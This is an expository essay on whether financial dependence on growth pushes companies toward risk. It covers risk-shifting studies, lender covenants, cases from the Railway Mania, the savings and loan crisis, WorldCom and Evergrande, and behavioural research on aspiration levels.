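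Fixed payments don't always push companies to expand. When a company has more cash than it can use well, interest payments can restrain its managers instead. But a growth-dependent company has already committed its income and pays for expansion with outside money, so interest payments will restrain its managers only if investors stop supplying that money.

Owners may also have something valuable to lose if the company fails. In 1990, the economist Michael Keeley applied this idea to American banks. When regulation limited competition, a bank's charter (its licence to operate) brought in steady profits, which a bank would lose if it failed. Keeley argued that growing competition made charters less valuable and that banks then took more risk.

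A valuable franchise encourages caution only while the safe choice can save the company, as the example of the two projects shows. Suppose the owners also have a licence worth 10 to them, which they keep only if the company repays its debt. At a debt of 80, the safe project is now worth 15 + 10 = 25 to them and the risky one 0.3 × (70 + 10) = 24, so they choose the safe one. At a debt of 100, the safe project cannot repay the debt, so choosing it would lose them the licence. The risky project gives them a 30% chance of keeping the licence, which raises the project's value to them from 15 to 18. The licence therefore makes gambling more attractive, unless the owners can use it to raise the missing 5.

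Managers' concern for their jobs can also favor either project, depending on the debt. Jensen and Meckling note that managers will try to avoid bankruptcy if they might lose their jobs and if their skills are worth more in this company than elsewhere. A manager who cares only about keeping the job would choose the safe project at a debt of 80, where it guarantees survival, and the risky one at a debt of 100, where only the risky project offers a chance of survival. A company can also lose customers before it fails. Jensen and Meckling give the example of computer buyers, who depend on the manufacturer for maintenance and software development and may buy from someone else if they doubt that it will stay in business.

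### Tests on companies in trouble

Taking large risks can get companies into trouble, so comparing troubled companies with healthy ones would not show whether trouble leads to risk-taking. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where something outside a company's control increased the pressure on it, or where gambling would leave a distinctive trace.

Assaf Eisdorfer used the second approach in 2008. In uncertain times, a healthy company will usually postpone an investment if it can, because it will know more later. But uncertainty makes the gamble more valuable to owners of a company near failure, so they may invest sooner. Eisdorfer found that when markets became more volatile, healthy companies invested less and distressed companies invested more.

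In *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2013) could not reliably reproduce this finding. They tried several reasonable measures of investment and uncertainty, with different economic controls. The results varied widely, and none showed a statistically significant increase in investment by companies that looked distressed.

They suspected that lenders were restraining companies known to be in trouble. To test this, they compared 1,132 American companies that were within ten years of filing for bankruptcy with 6,157 that were not. They used the Z-score, a common formula that predicts bankruptcy from figures such as profits, sales and debts, to check which companies had looked unhealthy at the time. A year before filing, 38% of the companies that would go bankrupt still had a passing score. Among companies on their way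 to bankruptcy, those that still looked healthy invested more when uncertainty rose, as the theory predicts, but those that looked distressed did not. The distressed-looking companies also had more covenants limiting their capital spending, with an average of 0.218 each, compared with 0.126 for the healthy-looking ones.

The study identified distressed companies by whether they later went bankrupt. A sound company that expanded boldly in an uncertain year, and failed because of it, would therefore be counted as already distressed when it expanded. Some of the apparent gambling by desperate owners may have been ordinary optimism by owners of sound companies.

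In *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2012) examined loans made by New Century, a large American lender of subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit), before and after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in the spring of 2004. The rise hurt New Century because it held a large portfolio of loans as an investment. It responded by making many interest-only loans, on which borrowers could put off repaying the principal. Landier and colleagues found that these loans were riskier and depended more on house prices.

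Suppose a family borrows 180 to buy a house worth 200, and after five years the house is worth only 170. With an interest-only loan, the family still owes 180 and cannot repay it by selling. With an ordinary thirty-year loan at 7%, it would owe about 169, and a sale would just cover the debt. New Century made interest-only loans, which was in effect a bet that house prices would keep rising. If prices fell sharply, its own lenders would share the loss. The company went bankrupt in early 2007.

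An earlier version of the study, *Going for broke* (2010), reports that New Century's interest-only loans went to households with high incomes and good credit scores, so the company did not simply start lending to worse borrowers. This makes it harder to tell a gamble from a change in business strategy. Competition or demand from borrowers could also have led to similar loans, and a study of one lender cannot show how other companies would react to the same loss.

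*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) tested the theory on 184 oil and gas companies. These companies report separately what they spend on exploratory wells, which search for new reserves, and on development wells, which extract known ones. In the sample, 26.4% of exploratory wells were unsuccessful, compared with 4.3% of development wells, so the share spent on exploration is a good measure of how much risk a company chooses.

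Gilje found the reverse of what the theory predicts. In years when a company's leverage was in the top quarter of the sample, the share of its investment that went to exploration was 21.6% lower. Companies also took less risk in the years before they declared bankruptcy. To separate cause from effect, Gilje compared companies whose leverage rose suddenly in the commodity price shocks of 1998 and 2008 with a control group. The affected companies reduced their risk, especially those with bank loans, with debts due soon, and with more numerous or stricter financial covenants. None of the banks had written a covenant about exploration itself.

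An exploratory well costs money long before it earns any, so some companies may have explored less because they could not pay for it. That would still be evidence that companies in trouble don't usually gamble, but only weak evidence about whether their owners wanted to.

Joshua Rauh (2009) studied company pension funds in the United States, which already hold money that a company near bankruptcy could move from bonds into shares. If the shares rose, the company could pay less into the fund. If they fell and the company failed, the pensioners and the government agency that insures pensions would bear most of the loss. Rauh found that companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans instead kept more of the money in cash and government debt. The same relationship appeared within individual companies as their circumstances changed.

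*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) uses hurricanes as an example of a shock and finds that some companies take more risk afterwards. It treats each company as a collection of businesses and estimates each business's risk from the share prices of other companies in its industry. It then compares the two years before a hurricane with the two years after, for companies inside and outside the affected counties.

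The response depended on how close a company had been to default before the storm:

- The safest 60% served as a comparison group.
- The next 30%, which were moderately distressed, moved towards riskier businesses, mainly by closing safer ones. Their estimated risk rose by about 1.2 percentage points, which was a larger increase than at least 90% of those in the whole sample.
- The most distressed 10% did not increase their risk, and may have reduced it slightly.

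The moderately distressed companies also moved their new investment towards industries with poor prospects. In normal times, they were 10 percentage points less likely than the most distressed group to fail within ten years, but after a hurricane they were 6 points more likely. Part of this reversal may have come from the most distressed companies becoming safer.

Aretz and colleagues think lenders explain the difference, because the most distressed companies had broken their covenants far more often. Among the moderately distressed companies, those that had kept to their covenants took more risk after a hurricane, while those that had broken them took less. A hurricane can also change a company's customers, workforce and prospects, which could lead it to restructure for other reasons. Aretz and colleagues tried to remove these effects by comparing troubled companies with healthy ones hit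 by the same storms, but the correction fails if the storms changed the prospects of troubled companies more.

### When owners are free to gamble

How close a company is to failure cannot by itself reconcile these results. In the example of the two projects, the owners' gain from gambling is zero at a debt of about 71, rises to 16.5 at a debt of 95, and falls back to zero at 150, when even success would not repay the lenders. This might explain why the most distressed companies did not gamble after hurricanes. But in the model in Purnanandam's *Financial distress and corporate risk management* (2008), moderately indebted companies protect themselves more as their debt rises and very indebted ones protect themselves less, which is close to the opposite of what happened after the hurricanes.

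Lender control fits the evidence better. It was associated with more caution among oil companies, companies hit by hurricanes, and companies that looked likely to go bankrupt. The last two results come from the same three researchers, so they are not fully independent, but Gilje reached a similar conclusion with different data. If this explanation is right, many owners want to gamble when their companies are in trouble, but their lenders stop them.

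Debts that fall due soon can therefore restrain a company as well as threaten it. A lender who decides every year whether to renew a loan can regularly object to what the company is doing. This also fits Chen's finding that startups became more cautious when they feared they could not raise money. This restraint is weaker if the company raised its money by selling shares, or owes money under long supply contracts that give the supplier no say in how the company is run. It disappears if the investors want the company to gamble, as a venture fund with stakes in twenty companies may.

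Lenders can stop a borrower from taking more risk only if they can see it happening. Standard accounting rules require oil companies to disclose exploration spending, so a bank can easily notice if a borrower suddenly starts drilling in unproven areas. The risk in New Century's interest-only loans may have been harder to judge. Homeowners with good credit scores would have had little trouble making their payments at first, and most of the danger would appear only if house prices fell or the principal came due.

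Risk-shifting also depends on how easily a company can change its risks. A mortgage lender can start making a different kind of loan within weeks, but a steelmaker cannot quickly become a software company. Aretz and colleagues report much more evidence of risk-shifting in financial firms, including American savings and loan associations, than in industrial ones, and this difference in flexibility may be one reason. Even after the hurricanes, companies took more risk mainly by closing businesses, which is quicker than opening them.

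These studies all measured financial risk, but a lender who prevents a financial gamble may do nothing about danger to outsiders. In the earlier example, the plant has assets of 600, a debt of 200 and a small chance of causing damage of 1,000. If the lender has legal priority over the victims, it recovers the full 200 whether or not there is an accident. It then has no financial reason to insist on the precautions, and might even prefer that the company skip them.

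## Railways, savings banks, telecoms and property developers

British railways in the 1840s, American savings banks in the 1980s, telephone companies around 2000 and the Chinese property developer Evergrande all expanded on financing that assumed further growth. All four cases ended in enormous losses, and critics of such financing often cite them. To test whether it pushes companies toward risky expansion, we need to know what had to keep growing in each case, what happened when growth slowed, which decisions became riskier as a result, and who bore the loss.

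### Railways with most of the money still to come

In the mid-1840s, a British investor could buy a share in a planned railway by paying a small deposit and promising to pay the rest when the company asked for it during construction. These requests were known as calls. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, counts 186 new railway companies with shares listed in London at the end of 1845. Their shareholders were liable for £158 million and had paid £15.6 million, enough to finance fewer than 19 of the 186 in full.

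A small deposit magnifies gains and losses, as debt does. Suppose a share costs £20 and its holder has paid £2 so far. If investors expect the share to be worth £22 once fully paid, the part-paid share is worth £4, and the holder has doubled their money. If they expect it to be worth £19, the part-paid share is worth £1, and the holder has lost half. Campbell finds that subscribers to new railways in 1845 gained 107% on average on the first day of trading, after allowing for market movements. If they had paid the whole price at the start, they would have gained about 7%.

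The railways therefore depended on shareholders paying in more money every year until the lines opened, which was easiest while share prices were rising. Prices fell from the autumn of 1845, but the heaviest calls came between 1846 and 1848. A shareholder without spare cash had to borrow or sell something, often other railway shares. If a shareholder had not paid after two months, the company could sue or begin to confiscate the share. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that shares did 9.7 percentage points worse than the market, on average, in the week of a call. Over the five weeks around the call the gap was only 4.7 points, which suggests that hurried selling caused some of the fall.

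Companies kept building anyway because, as Odlyzko (2010) explains in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for nothing. Suppose a mile of railway costs £30,000, of which the company has already spent £20,000, and will earn £650 a year once it opens. That is a return of 2.2% on the whole cost, too low to justify starting the line, but 6.5% on the £10,000 still to be spent, which is enough to justify finishing it. Railway investment peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. It was about £44 million that year, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

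These figures for cost and profit are close to what investors got. Odlyzko (2012) reports in *The Railway Mania* that promoters typically promised a construction cost of about £20,000 a mile and annual revenue of £2,000 a mile. The table applies the average errors he found to a mile of new line.

| | Promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| Annual revenue | £2,000 | £1,300 |
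| Running costs as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
| Annual profit | £1,200 | £650 |
| Return on construction cost | 6% | 2.2% |

It is less clear that financing pushed the railways into building so much. McCartney's *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain* (2024) points out that established, previously successful companies did most of the expanding. These companies already had lines that paid good dividends, so they did not need to grow to pay their bills.

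Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that the established companies expanded out of fear of their rivals. All of them might have been better off if none had expanded, but a company that didn't expand while others did would have lost traffic. Campbell and Turner used timetables from 1843 and 1850 to work out which routes had a competing line. They then calculated that the established companies would have faced more competition if they had not expanded and others had built the same lines. The companies that would have faced the most competition also expanded the most.

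McCartney replies that the established companies began the expansion, so it can't have been only a response to newcomers. Campbell and Turner also show that larger railways earned higher returns on their capital in 1850. But they had full profit figures for only 17 companies, and profitable railways may have found it easier to grow. Whoever is right, rivalry explains the decision to expand better than a need to meet existing obligations does.

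Railway expansion created fixed obligations. Large railways often leased smaller lines to keep them out of rivals' hands, and guaranteed a dividend in return. When a leased line earned less than the guarantee, the larger company had to pay the difference from what its other lines earned.

Some boards made their results look better than they were. A company with 250 miles of track open, for example, might count the revenue from all of it as profit on the 150 miles whose shareholders were already entitled to dividends. Shareholders sometimes knew about this and approved. In 1848, the pamphleteer Arthur Smith claimed that railways made no profit at all and paid dividends out of new investors' money. If he had been right, dividends would have stopped when new investment dried up in the early 1850s, but they only fell. Odlyzko concludes that high costs and low revenues caused the disaster, and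 that creative accounting only hid it for a time.

Ordinary shareholders bore most of the loss. Railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had once reached £120 but were worth £20 by the end of 1849. Odlyzko notes, however, that railway bondholders, and the shareholders of lines that larger companies acquired, almost always did very well.

In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner find that railway insiders invested large sums of their own and did no better than other experienced investors. Risk-shifting, in which insiders gamble with other people's money, is therefore unlikely to explain most of what happened. Some of the damage reached people who owned no shares, because railway investment competed with trade for money. A parliamentary committee listed railway investment among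 the causes of the commercial crisis of 1847.

### Savings banks that could not afford to stand still

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed interest rates. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more but still collected the old rates from borrowers. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* records that thrifts lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 of them, with assets of $220 billion, were insolvent.

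A thrift in this position could try to outgrow its losses. Suppose it has 100 of old mortgages paying 8% and pays depositors 11%, so it loses 3 a year. If it can make new home loans at 12.5%, it earns 1.5 on each further 100 it borrows and lends, and would have to triple in size to break even. If it lends to property developers at 14% instead, it earns 3 on each further 100 and needs only to double. Riskier loans reduce the growth it needs, as long as the borrowers pay.

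Rising interest rates, not reckless expansion, made the thrifts insolvent. They came to depend on growth only afterward, because it offered a way to avoid admitting the insolvency.

The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, made this easier by cutting the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 3%, and by calculating the requirement on their average deposits over five years. A thrift whose deposits stayed at 100 for four years and then jumped to 300 had an average of 140, so it needed capital of 4.2, which was only 1.4% of its current deposits. New thrifts could hold even less, and the FDIC notes that $2 million of capital could support $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year.

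Mergers could also produce profits on paper. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that had a mortgage of $100,000 at 8%. Because market rates were above 8%, the mortgage was worth only $80,000. The buyer recorded the missing $20,000 as goodwill, an intangible asset, and could write it off over 40 years at $500 a year. It could also count the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. Together, these entries would add $1,500 a year to its reported profit for ten years, then subtract $500 a year for the next thirty. To keep reporting such gains, a thrift had to keep merging with other thrifts.

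Thrifts' total assets grew by 42% between 1982 and 1984. The insurance fund insured their deposits, so depositors had little reason to ask what the thrifts did with the money. Thrifts therefore lacked the restraint that banks imposed on indebted oil companies. The government was in the lender's position, but in early 1983 closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost about $25 billion, and the insurance fund had $6.3 billion. According to the FDIC, examiners were also few and poorly trained for the new kinds of lending. Until 1987, they had no authority to classify a thrift's loans by how likely borrowers were to repay.

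Economists usually explained what followed as risk-shifting by the owners of insolvent thrifts. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, argue that this doesn't fit how many thrifts behaved. Someone who gambles on a loan still wants it to succeed, so they check whether the borrower can repay. Many thrifts did not keep proper loan records, and some did not even ask borrowers for an application.

Akerlof and Romer propose that these owners were taking money out of their thrifts and leaving the government to pay the thrifts' debts. In their simplest version, V is what the thrift is worth if its owner runs it well, and M is the most the rules allow the owner to take out. The owner does best by running the thrift properly if M is smaller than V, and by taking M and letting the thrift fail if M is larger.

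Suppose the thrift's true value, V, is 10, but the owner can take out 15 if the thrift makes loans that show high profits now and will lose 60 later. For example, the thrift can lend a developer 120 for an office block that costs 100, and the developer can use the other 20 to pay the thrift's fees and the first interest. The thrift then reports income of 20, although no money has come in from outside. The owner gains 5 by taking 15 instead of 10, but the loans reduce the thrift's true value by 60, to −50. After the owner has taken 15, the government must cover 65.

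Looting differs from risk-shifting because it requires neither uncertainty nor financial trouble. In the example, the thrift is solvent until its owner chooses to bankrupt it. Akerlof and Romer name poor accounting, weak regulation, low penalties and a government guarantee as the conditions for looting. If they are right, some of the reckless growth of the 1980s happened because owners wanted to raise reported profits, and so the amount they could take, rather than because they were under pressure to grow.

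Akerlof and Romer do not claim that every thrift behaved this way. Looting was easiest where one person or company owned the thrift, which the rules had prevented until the 1980s. In 1980, only a fifth of federally insured thrifts had shareholders, and the rest belonged to their depositors. Akerlof and Romer cite a 1988 trade in which San Jacinto Savings and Loan in Houston gave real estate to its owner, Southmark, in exchange for a group of companies. An investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the trade, but by 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

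The whole crisis cost about $160 billion. Taxpayers had paid $124 billion of this by the end of 2004, according to Econlib, an online economics library, and healthy thrifts and banks had paid about $30 billion through special charges. The difference between $160 billion and the $25 billion estimate for 1983 can't simply be blamed on gambling and looting. The earlier figure is based on the assumption that insolvent thrifts owed 10% more than their assets were worth, and property prices in Texas later collapsed, which would have hurt careful lenders too. Delay was expensive, but we can't tell from these totals how much of the cost came from any one motive.

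### WorldCom and the telecom build-out

After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable between cities. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance networks cost around $100 billion. The builders expected internet traffic to fill them, and many relied on a claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, made by UUNET, the internet business of the telephone company WorldCom.

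In 2000, UUNET's managers were still predicting that traffic would grow at least a million-fold in five years. It was roughly doubling every year, which would multiply it by 32 over five years. At that rate, a company that had built for even a thousandth of the predicted growth would have had about thirty times the capacity that traffic growth required.

Equipment makers kept construction going by lending customers the money to buy their products. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone company, which spent much of it on Lucent equipment. A supplier that does this reports higher sales while the customer can still raise money elsewhere, but it loses both the sale and the loan if the customer fails. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

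WorldCom had grown by buying more than sixty other companies, mostly with its own shares. In 1998 it bought MCI, a much larger telephone company, for about $40 billion. It then agreed to buy Sprint, but the companies gave up the plan in July 2000 after competition authorities objected. Like the conglomerate whose purchases had to double each time, WorldCom had run out of companies large enough to keep it growing.

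It had also signed long leases for network capacity because it expected more traffic. These worked like take-or-pay contracts, so when demand fell short, the cost of the leased lines rose as a share of revenue.

In 2003, a special investigative committee of WorldCom's board reported that finance staff had first reduced reported line costs by drawing on money the company had set aside for future bills. From early 2001, they recorded part of these costs as investment, which spread the expense over later years. The committee found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and early 2002, over $7 billion of them in line costs.

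This case closely follows the first four links of the chain. WorldCom had taken on fixed commitments in the expectation of growth, growth fell short, and its managers invented profits, which they would have had no reason to do if sales had kept rising. The committee laid much of the blame on the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who insisted on meeting growth targets. Ebbers had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, and the board provided more than $400 million in loans and guarantees so that he would not have to sell them. His finances therefore depended on the share price even more than the company's did. Other telephone companies suffered from the same glut without inventing profits on this scale, so the shortfall alone cannot explain the fraud.

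WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. Its shareholders lost everything, bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The economist Gregory Sidak argued in 2003 that WorldCom's false traffic figures and accounts also hurt competitors by encouraging them to build too much and chase profits that did not exist.

### Evergrande and the buyers who paid first

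Chinese property developers usually sell flats before building them, and the buyers pay most or all of the price in advance, often with a mortgage. A developer can use this money to buy land for its next project.

Suppose a developer sells a set of flats for 100. It pays 30 for the land at once and 60 for building work the following year, so every flat is profitable. In the second year, sales rise to 150. After paying 45 for land and 60 to build the first year's flats, the developer has 45 left and spends it on more land. In the third year, sales fall back to 100. After paying 30 for the land under those flats, the developer has 70 left, but it needs 90 to build the flats it sold the year before. It is 20 short, and buyers who have already paid may not get their homes.

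Evergrande became one of China's largest developers by financing itself in this way and by borrowing heavily. In August 2020, the Chinese government set limits for large developers, which became known as the "three red lines". A developer had to keep:

- its liabilities, leaving out buyers' advance payments, at or below 70% of its assets
- its debt, after subtracting its cash, no larger than its owners' capital
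- enough cash to cover its short-term debt.

A developer that missed all three could not increase its interest-bearing debt at all. Evergrande missed all three.

Within weeks it was offering 30% off its flats to raise cash. It also delayed payments to contractors and sold high-interest investment products to the public and its own staff. It defaulted on its foreign bonds in December 2021, and a Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024. China's securities regulator later found that its main subsidiary had overstated revenue by a total of 564 billion yuan (about $78 billion) in 2019 and 2020 by recording sales too early. The false accounts therefore began before the borrowing limits, while the company still appeared to be growing.

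Evergrande also made its riskiest decisions before the limits, when it used buyers' money to acquire more land and expanded into electric cars and other businesses. After the limits, it was mainly trying to raise cash, and much of what it did moved the risk to people with less information than a bank. At the end of 2022, it owed about 2.4 trillion yuan, including around 720 billion to customers, mostly people waiting for homes, and about a trillion to suppliers and others with unpaid bills.

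Evergrande shows how hard it is to stop a company that depends on growth. The government limited new borrowing to make developers safer, but this was the shock that Evergrande could least withstand. A more gradual limit might have given it time to finish more homes, but it might also have let the company sell more homes that it could not finish.

### Companies that needed growth and got it

WorldCom and Evergrande are well known because they failed. We can't tell from a list of failures whether dependence on growth makes companies more likely to fail, because the list leaves out the survivors. Suppose 60 of the 100 largest corporate failures had depended on growth. If 60% of all companies in the same industries also depended on it, then growth-dependent companies were no more likely to fail than the others.

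The railways provide a counterexample from only a decade earlier. In the mid-1830s, British investors backed a wave of new lines that eventually cost about £75 million, 50% more than first planned. Share prices collapsed, and at the end of 1841 a railway newspaper admitted that investors would have done better putting their money into almost anything else. The boom would have counted as another failure at that point, but two years later trade had recovered and dividends had risen. In *This time is different* (2010), Odlyzko calls the episode giant, wildly speculative and profitable for investors. The boom's success helped to persuade investors in the 1840s to ignore the sceptics.

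Amazon is a more recent survivor. It lost $720 million in 1999 and needed outside money to continue. In February 2000, it raised about $670 million by selling European investors convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares. Internet shares began to collapse the following month. Amazon lost another $1.4 billion that year, and in June a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, Ravi Suria, warned that it could run out of cash. It ended the year with $1.1 billion in cash and securities, and would have had less than half that without the bond sale.

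When growth slowed, Amazon became more careful. It dismissed 1,300 people in early 2001 and closed warehouses. Its revenue grew by 13% that year, compared with 68% the year before, yet it made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001. It had depended on growth and got much less than it expected, but it had enough cash to cut costs before running out. If it had tried to sell the bonds a few months later, it might have failed as eToys did.

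### Does fast growth predict losses?

Banks are a better test than famous cases because thousands of them publish comparable accounts, whether or not they fail. *Loan growth and riskiness of banks* (Foos, Norden and Weber, 2010) covers more than 16,000 banks in 16 countries from 1997 to 2007 and compares each bank's loan growth with that of the typical bank in its country in the same year. Banks that grew unusually fast had to set aside more money for bad loans over the next three years. They also earned less interest relative to their lending and had lower capital ratios.

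In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) used data on American banks from 1973 to 2014 to compare the quarter whose lending had grown fastest over three years with the slowest quarter. Over the next three years, the fast-growing banks' shares did significantly worse. These banks' return on assets also fell, and they increased their reserves against bad loans. Mergers did not explain the difference.

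These samples include banks that survived, so they show that fast lending growth tends to come before losses, but not that the banks needed to grow. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that bankers, analysts and investors were all too optimistic about loans made during rapid growth. The shares of fast-growing banks later did worse than others. If investors had understood that managers were knowingly making bad loans to keep up with their obligations, share prices would already have been low. But the shares could have done equally badly if managers had hidden the risk from investors, so the result doesn't rule out financial pressure. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally fast-growing banks with different obligations.

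Over-optimism also fits the start of the railway and telecom booms, when investors risked their own money on forecasts that were badly wrong. The need to keep growing explains more of what happened after companies had made commitments based on those forecasts. For example, optimism about traffic does not explain why WorldCom's managers began to falsify line costs.

### What the public lost and what it kept

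Thrift depositors got their insured money back, but taxpayers who had never dealt with a thrift paid most of the bill. Railway shareholders lost heavily, but the country got a network roughly three times as long as it had in 1845. Odlyzko points out that rail travel was also much safer than travel by stagecoach. Physical danger to outsiders was not the main harm in any of the four cases, so they are weak evidence on whether financial pressure makes a dangerous technology more dangerous.

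Fibre also outlasted the companies that laid it. Only a small share of the new long-distance fibre was carrying traffic when the market crashed, partly because putting extra strands in a trench costs little. Later owners bought networks cheaply and used them as traffic grew. A half-built block of flats is much less useful, and buyers who had borrowed to pay for a flat in one still owed the bank.

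Some writers conclude that bubbles are worth having for what they leave behind. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this to several historians of the railway boom and found them less enthusiastic. The railways built in the boom are best compared with those Britain could have built for the same money. In 1844, the government set up a Railway Board to judge new schemes as parts of one national network. Campbell and Turner report that Parliament ignored about a third of its recommendations, and the board no longer existed by July 1845. Companies went on to build lines through thinly populated districts and alongside existing routes, and in 1850 two-thirds of established companies' routes had an alternative by rail.

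## How growth targets change decisions inside an organisation

Managers often compare this year's result with a target, and they behave differently depending on whether they have reached it. They do this more often than they compare the average payoffs of different projects, as the owners in the risk-shifting examples do. Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of business decisions on this observation about targets in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, managers want a result that is good enough rather than the highest possible profit, and they look for new ways of doing things mainly when they fall short. The aspiration level is the result they treat as the line between success and failure.

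### How last year's growth becomes this year's target

Aspiration levels move with experience. A common version of the rule is

A(t) = αA(t−1) + (1 − α)P(t−1),

where A(t) is the aspiration level for year t, P(t−1) is the result achieved the year before, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, managers mostly keep their old target. If it is 0.1, they mostly adopt last year's result as the new one.

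A hypothetical company's revenue has doubled every year for so long that its managers expect 100% growth. Growth then drops to 40% and stays there.

| Year at 40% growth | Target if α = 0.3 | Shortfall | Target if α = 0.8 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60 points | 100% | 60 points |
| 2 | 58% | 18 points | 88% | 48 points |
| 3 | 45% | 5 points | 78% | 38 points |
| 4 | 42% | 2 points | 71% | 31 points |

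These managers at first see 40% growth as a serious failure, though most owners would be delighted with it. How long the managers see it that way depends on α. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) estimated α at 0.1 to 0.3 for Japanese shipbuilders, depending on the measure of profit. If these managers adjust their growth targets as quickly as the shipbuilders adjusted their profit targets, they would be used to 40% within about three years.

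Growth that slows a little every year is harder for managers to get used to, because their target lags behind each fall. With α at 0.3, if growth falls from 100% to 80%, 60%, 40% and then 20%, they miss their target by 20, 26, 28 and 28 percentage points. No company can keep doubling for long, so the managers of a fast-growing one are likely to go through several years that feel like failure, even if the business is healthy.

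Competitors' results also affect a company's growth target. In Cyert and March's full model, as Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe it, the target is a weighted sum of the old target, the company's own last result and the results of comparable organisations. Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If competitors double in size every year, the target of a company that grows 40% a year settles at about 66%, so the company keeps missing it. A field study, *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, confirmed that the old target and the last shortfall both affect the next target, but *Aspiration Adaptation* lists conflicting findings on which influence is strongest.

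Pressure to grow is different from financial dependence on growth, and a company can have either without the other. If a company has signed contracts it can pay for only by doubling its revenue, it still owes the same payments after its managers lower their target and become content with 40% growth. Managers may also panic over 40% growth at a company that has no debts and could pay its bills without growing at all.

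### Attention to the target or to survival

Missing a target could make managers take more risk or less. March and Zur Shapira proposed in 1987 and 1992 that the effect depends on whether managers focus on the target or on the survival point, a result so poor that the company fails. In their account, managers who focus on the target take more risk the further they fall below it, but those who focus on the survival point take less risk the closer they get to it.

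For example, two companies both want a profit of 10. Each can choose a safe plan that will earn 6, or a risky one with an even chance of earning 16 or losing 8. The risky plan earns only 4 on average, but the safe plan cannot reach the target. One company has reserves of 20 and could survive a loss of 8, but the other has reserves of only 5 and would be ruined. The risky plan may well tempt the managers of the company with larger reserves, while the managers of the other will probably choose the safe plan.

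If the second company also has to pay 15 at the end of the year, the safe plan will leave it with 5 + 6 = 11 and it will certainly fail. The risky plan gives it an even chance of having 21 and surviving. It needs a profit of 10 to survive, so the target and the survival point are now the same, and a manager who cares only about survival should choose the risky plan. March and Shapira's prediction of caution near failure makes sense if a cautious choice would let the company survive, but a growth-dependent company whose growth has fallen short may not have such a choice.

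Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, gave a different reason to expect caution. They argued that when something threatens an organisation's vital interests, its members take in less information and a few people at the top make more of the decisions. The organisation then falls back on whatever it has practised most. They drew on earlier research, including experiments on people under stress, and collected no new data. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the work that followed and concluded that researchers still need to clarify which threats make organisations rigid, and in what circumstances.

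Rigidity would look like caution in a company that has always been careful, but a company that has bought forty competitors in ten years might respond to a threat by buying another, with fewer people present to object. Staw and colleagues allowed that rigidity could help as well as harm. A well-practised response may be right if the company has met the problem before, but few companies will have had much practice at shrinking.

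### What companies do below the target

In their review, Audia and Greve found only six studies of how companies' risk-taking changed as their results fell further below the aspiration level. Companies took more risk in four of the studies and less in the other two.

A study of 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995 treated factory expansion as a risky decision, because demand for ships fluctuates widely and a shipyard's equipment is hard to dispose of. It predicted that managers of large companies, which can survive many bad years, would concentrate on their target and expand when they missed it. Managers of small companies would worry about survival and hold back.

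The results were broadly as predicted. Audia and Greve's estimates imply that if return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell ten percentage points further below its usual level, the smallest firm would end the year with about 7% less machinery than otherwise, and the largest with about 31% more. After expanding, small firms also spent more of their cash on interest, while large firms did not, which suggests that small firms had good reason to be careful. In some versions of the analysis, however, large firms showed no reliable reaction to poor results.

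The sample is small, and large companies differ from small ones in more than their ability to survive. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) avoided that problem with four randomised experiments. In the first, people focusing on a target chose a risky option more often when they were below it than above it. Because participants were assigned at random, the result can't be due to bold people paying more attention to targets. However, the participants did not risk losing a company.

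Audia and Greve describe the small shipbuilders' behaviour as threat rigidity. The behaviour also fits March and Shapira, who would expect managers to avoid risk deliberately when failure is close. Researchers can't tell from investment figures whether managers considered an expansion and sensibly refused it, or were too anxious to consider it. They would need to know who took part in the decision and what alternatives they discussed.

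Both explanations fit Chen's finding that startups worried about funding were cautious. Risk-taking by large companies below target is harder to reconcile with the idea that threat always leads to caution, unless their managers did not feel threatened. If a financial cushion makes a company bolder, then a company that has just raised a lot of money and misses its growth target may take more risk than one about to run out of money.

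### When growth itself is the target

Most of this research concerns profit, but managers can also have a target for size. Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, proposed that they set it by looking at other companies. In data on general insurers, companies below their size target grew more. The shipbuilders, by contrast, judged their profits by their own past results and did not react to other firms' results.

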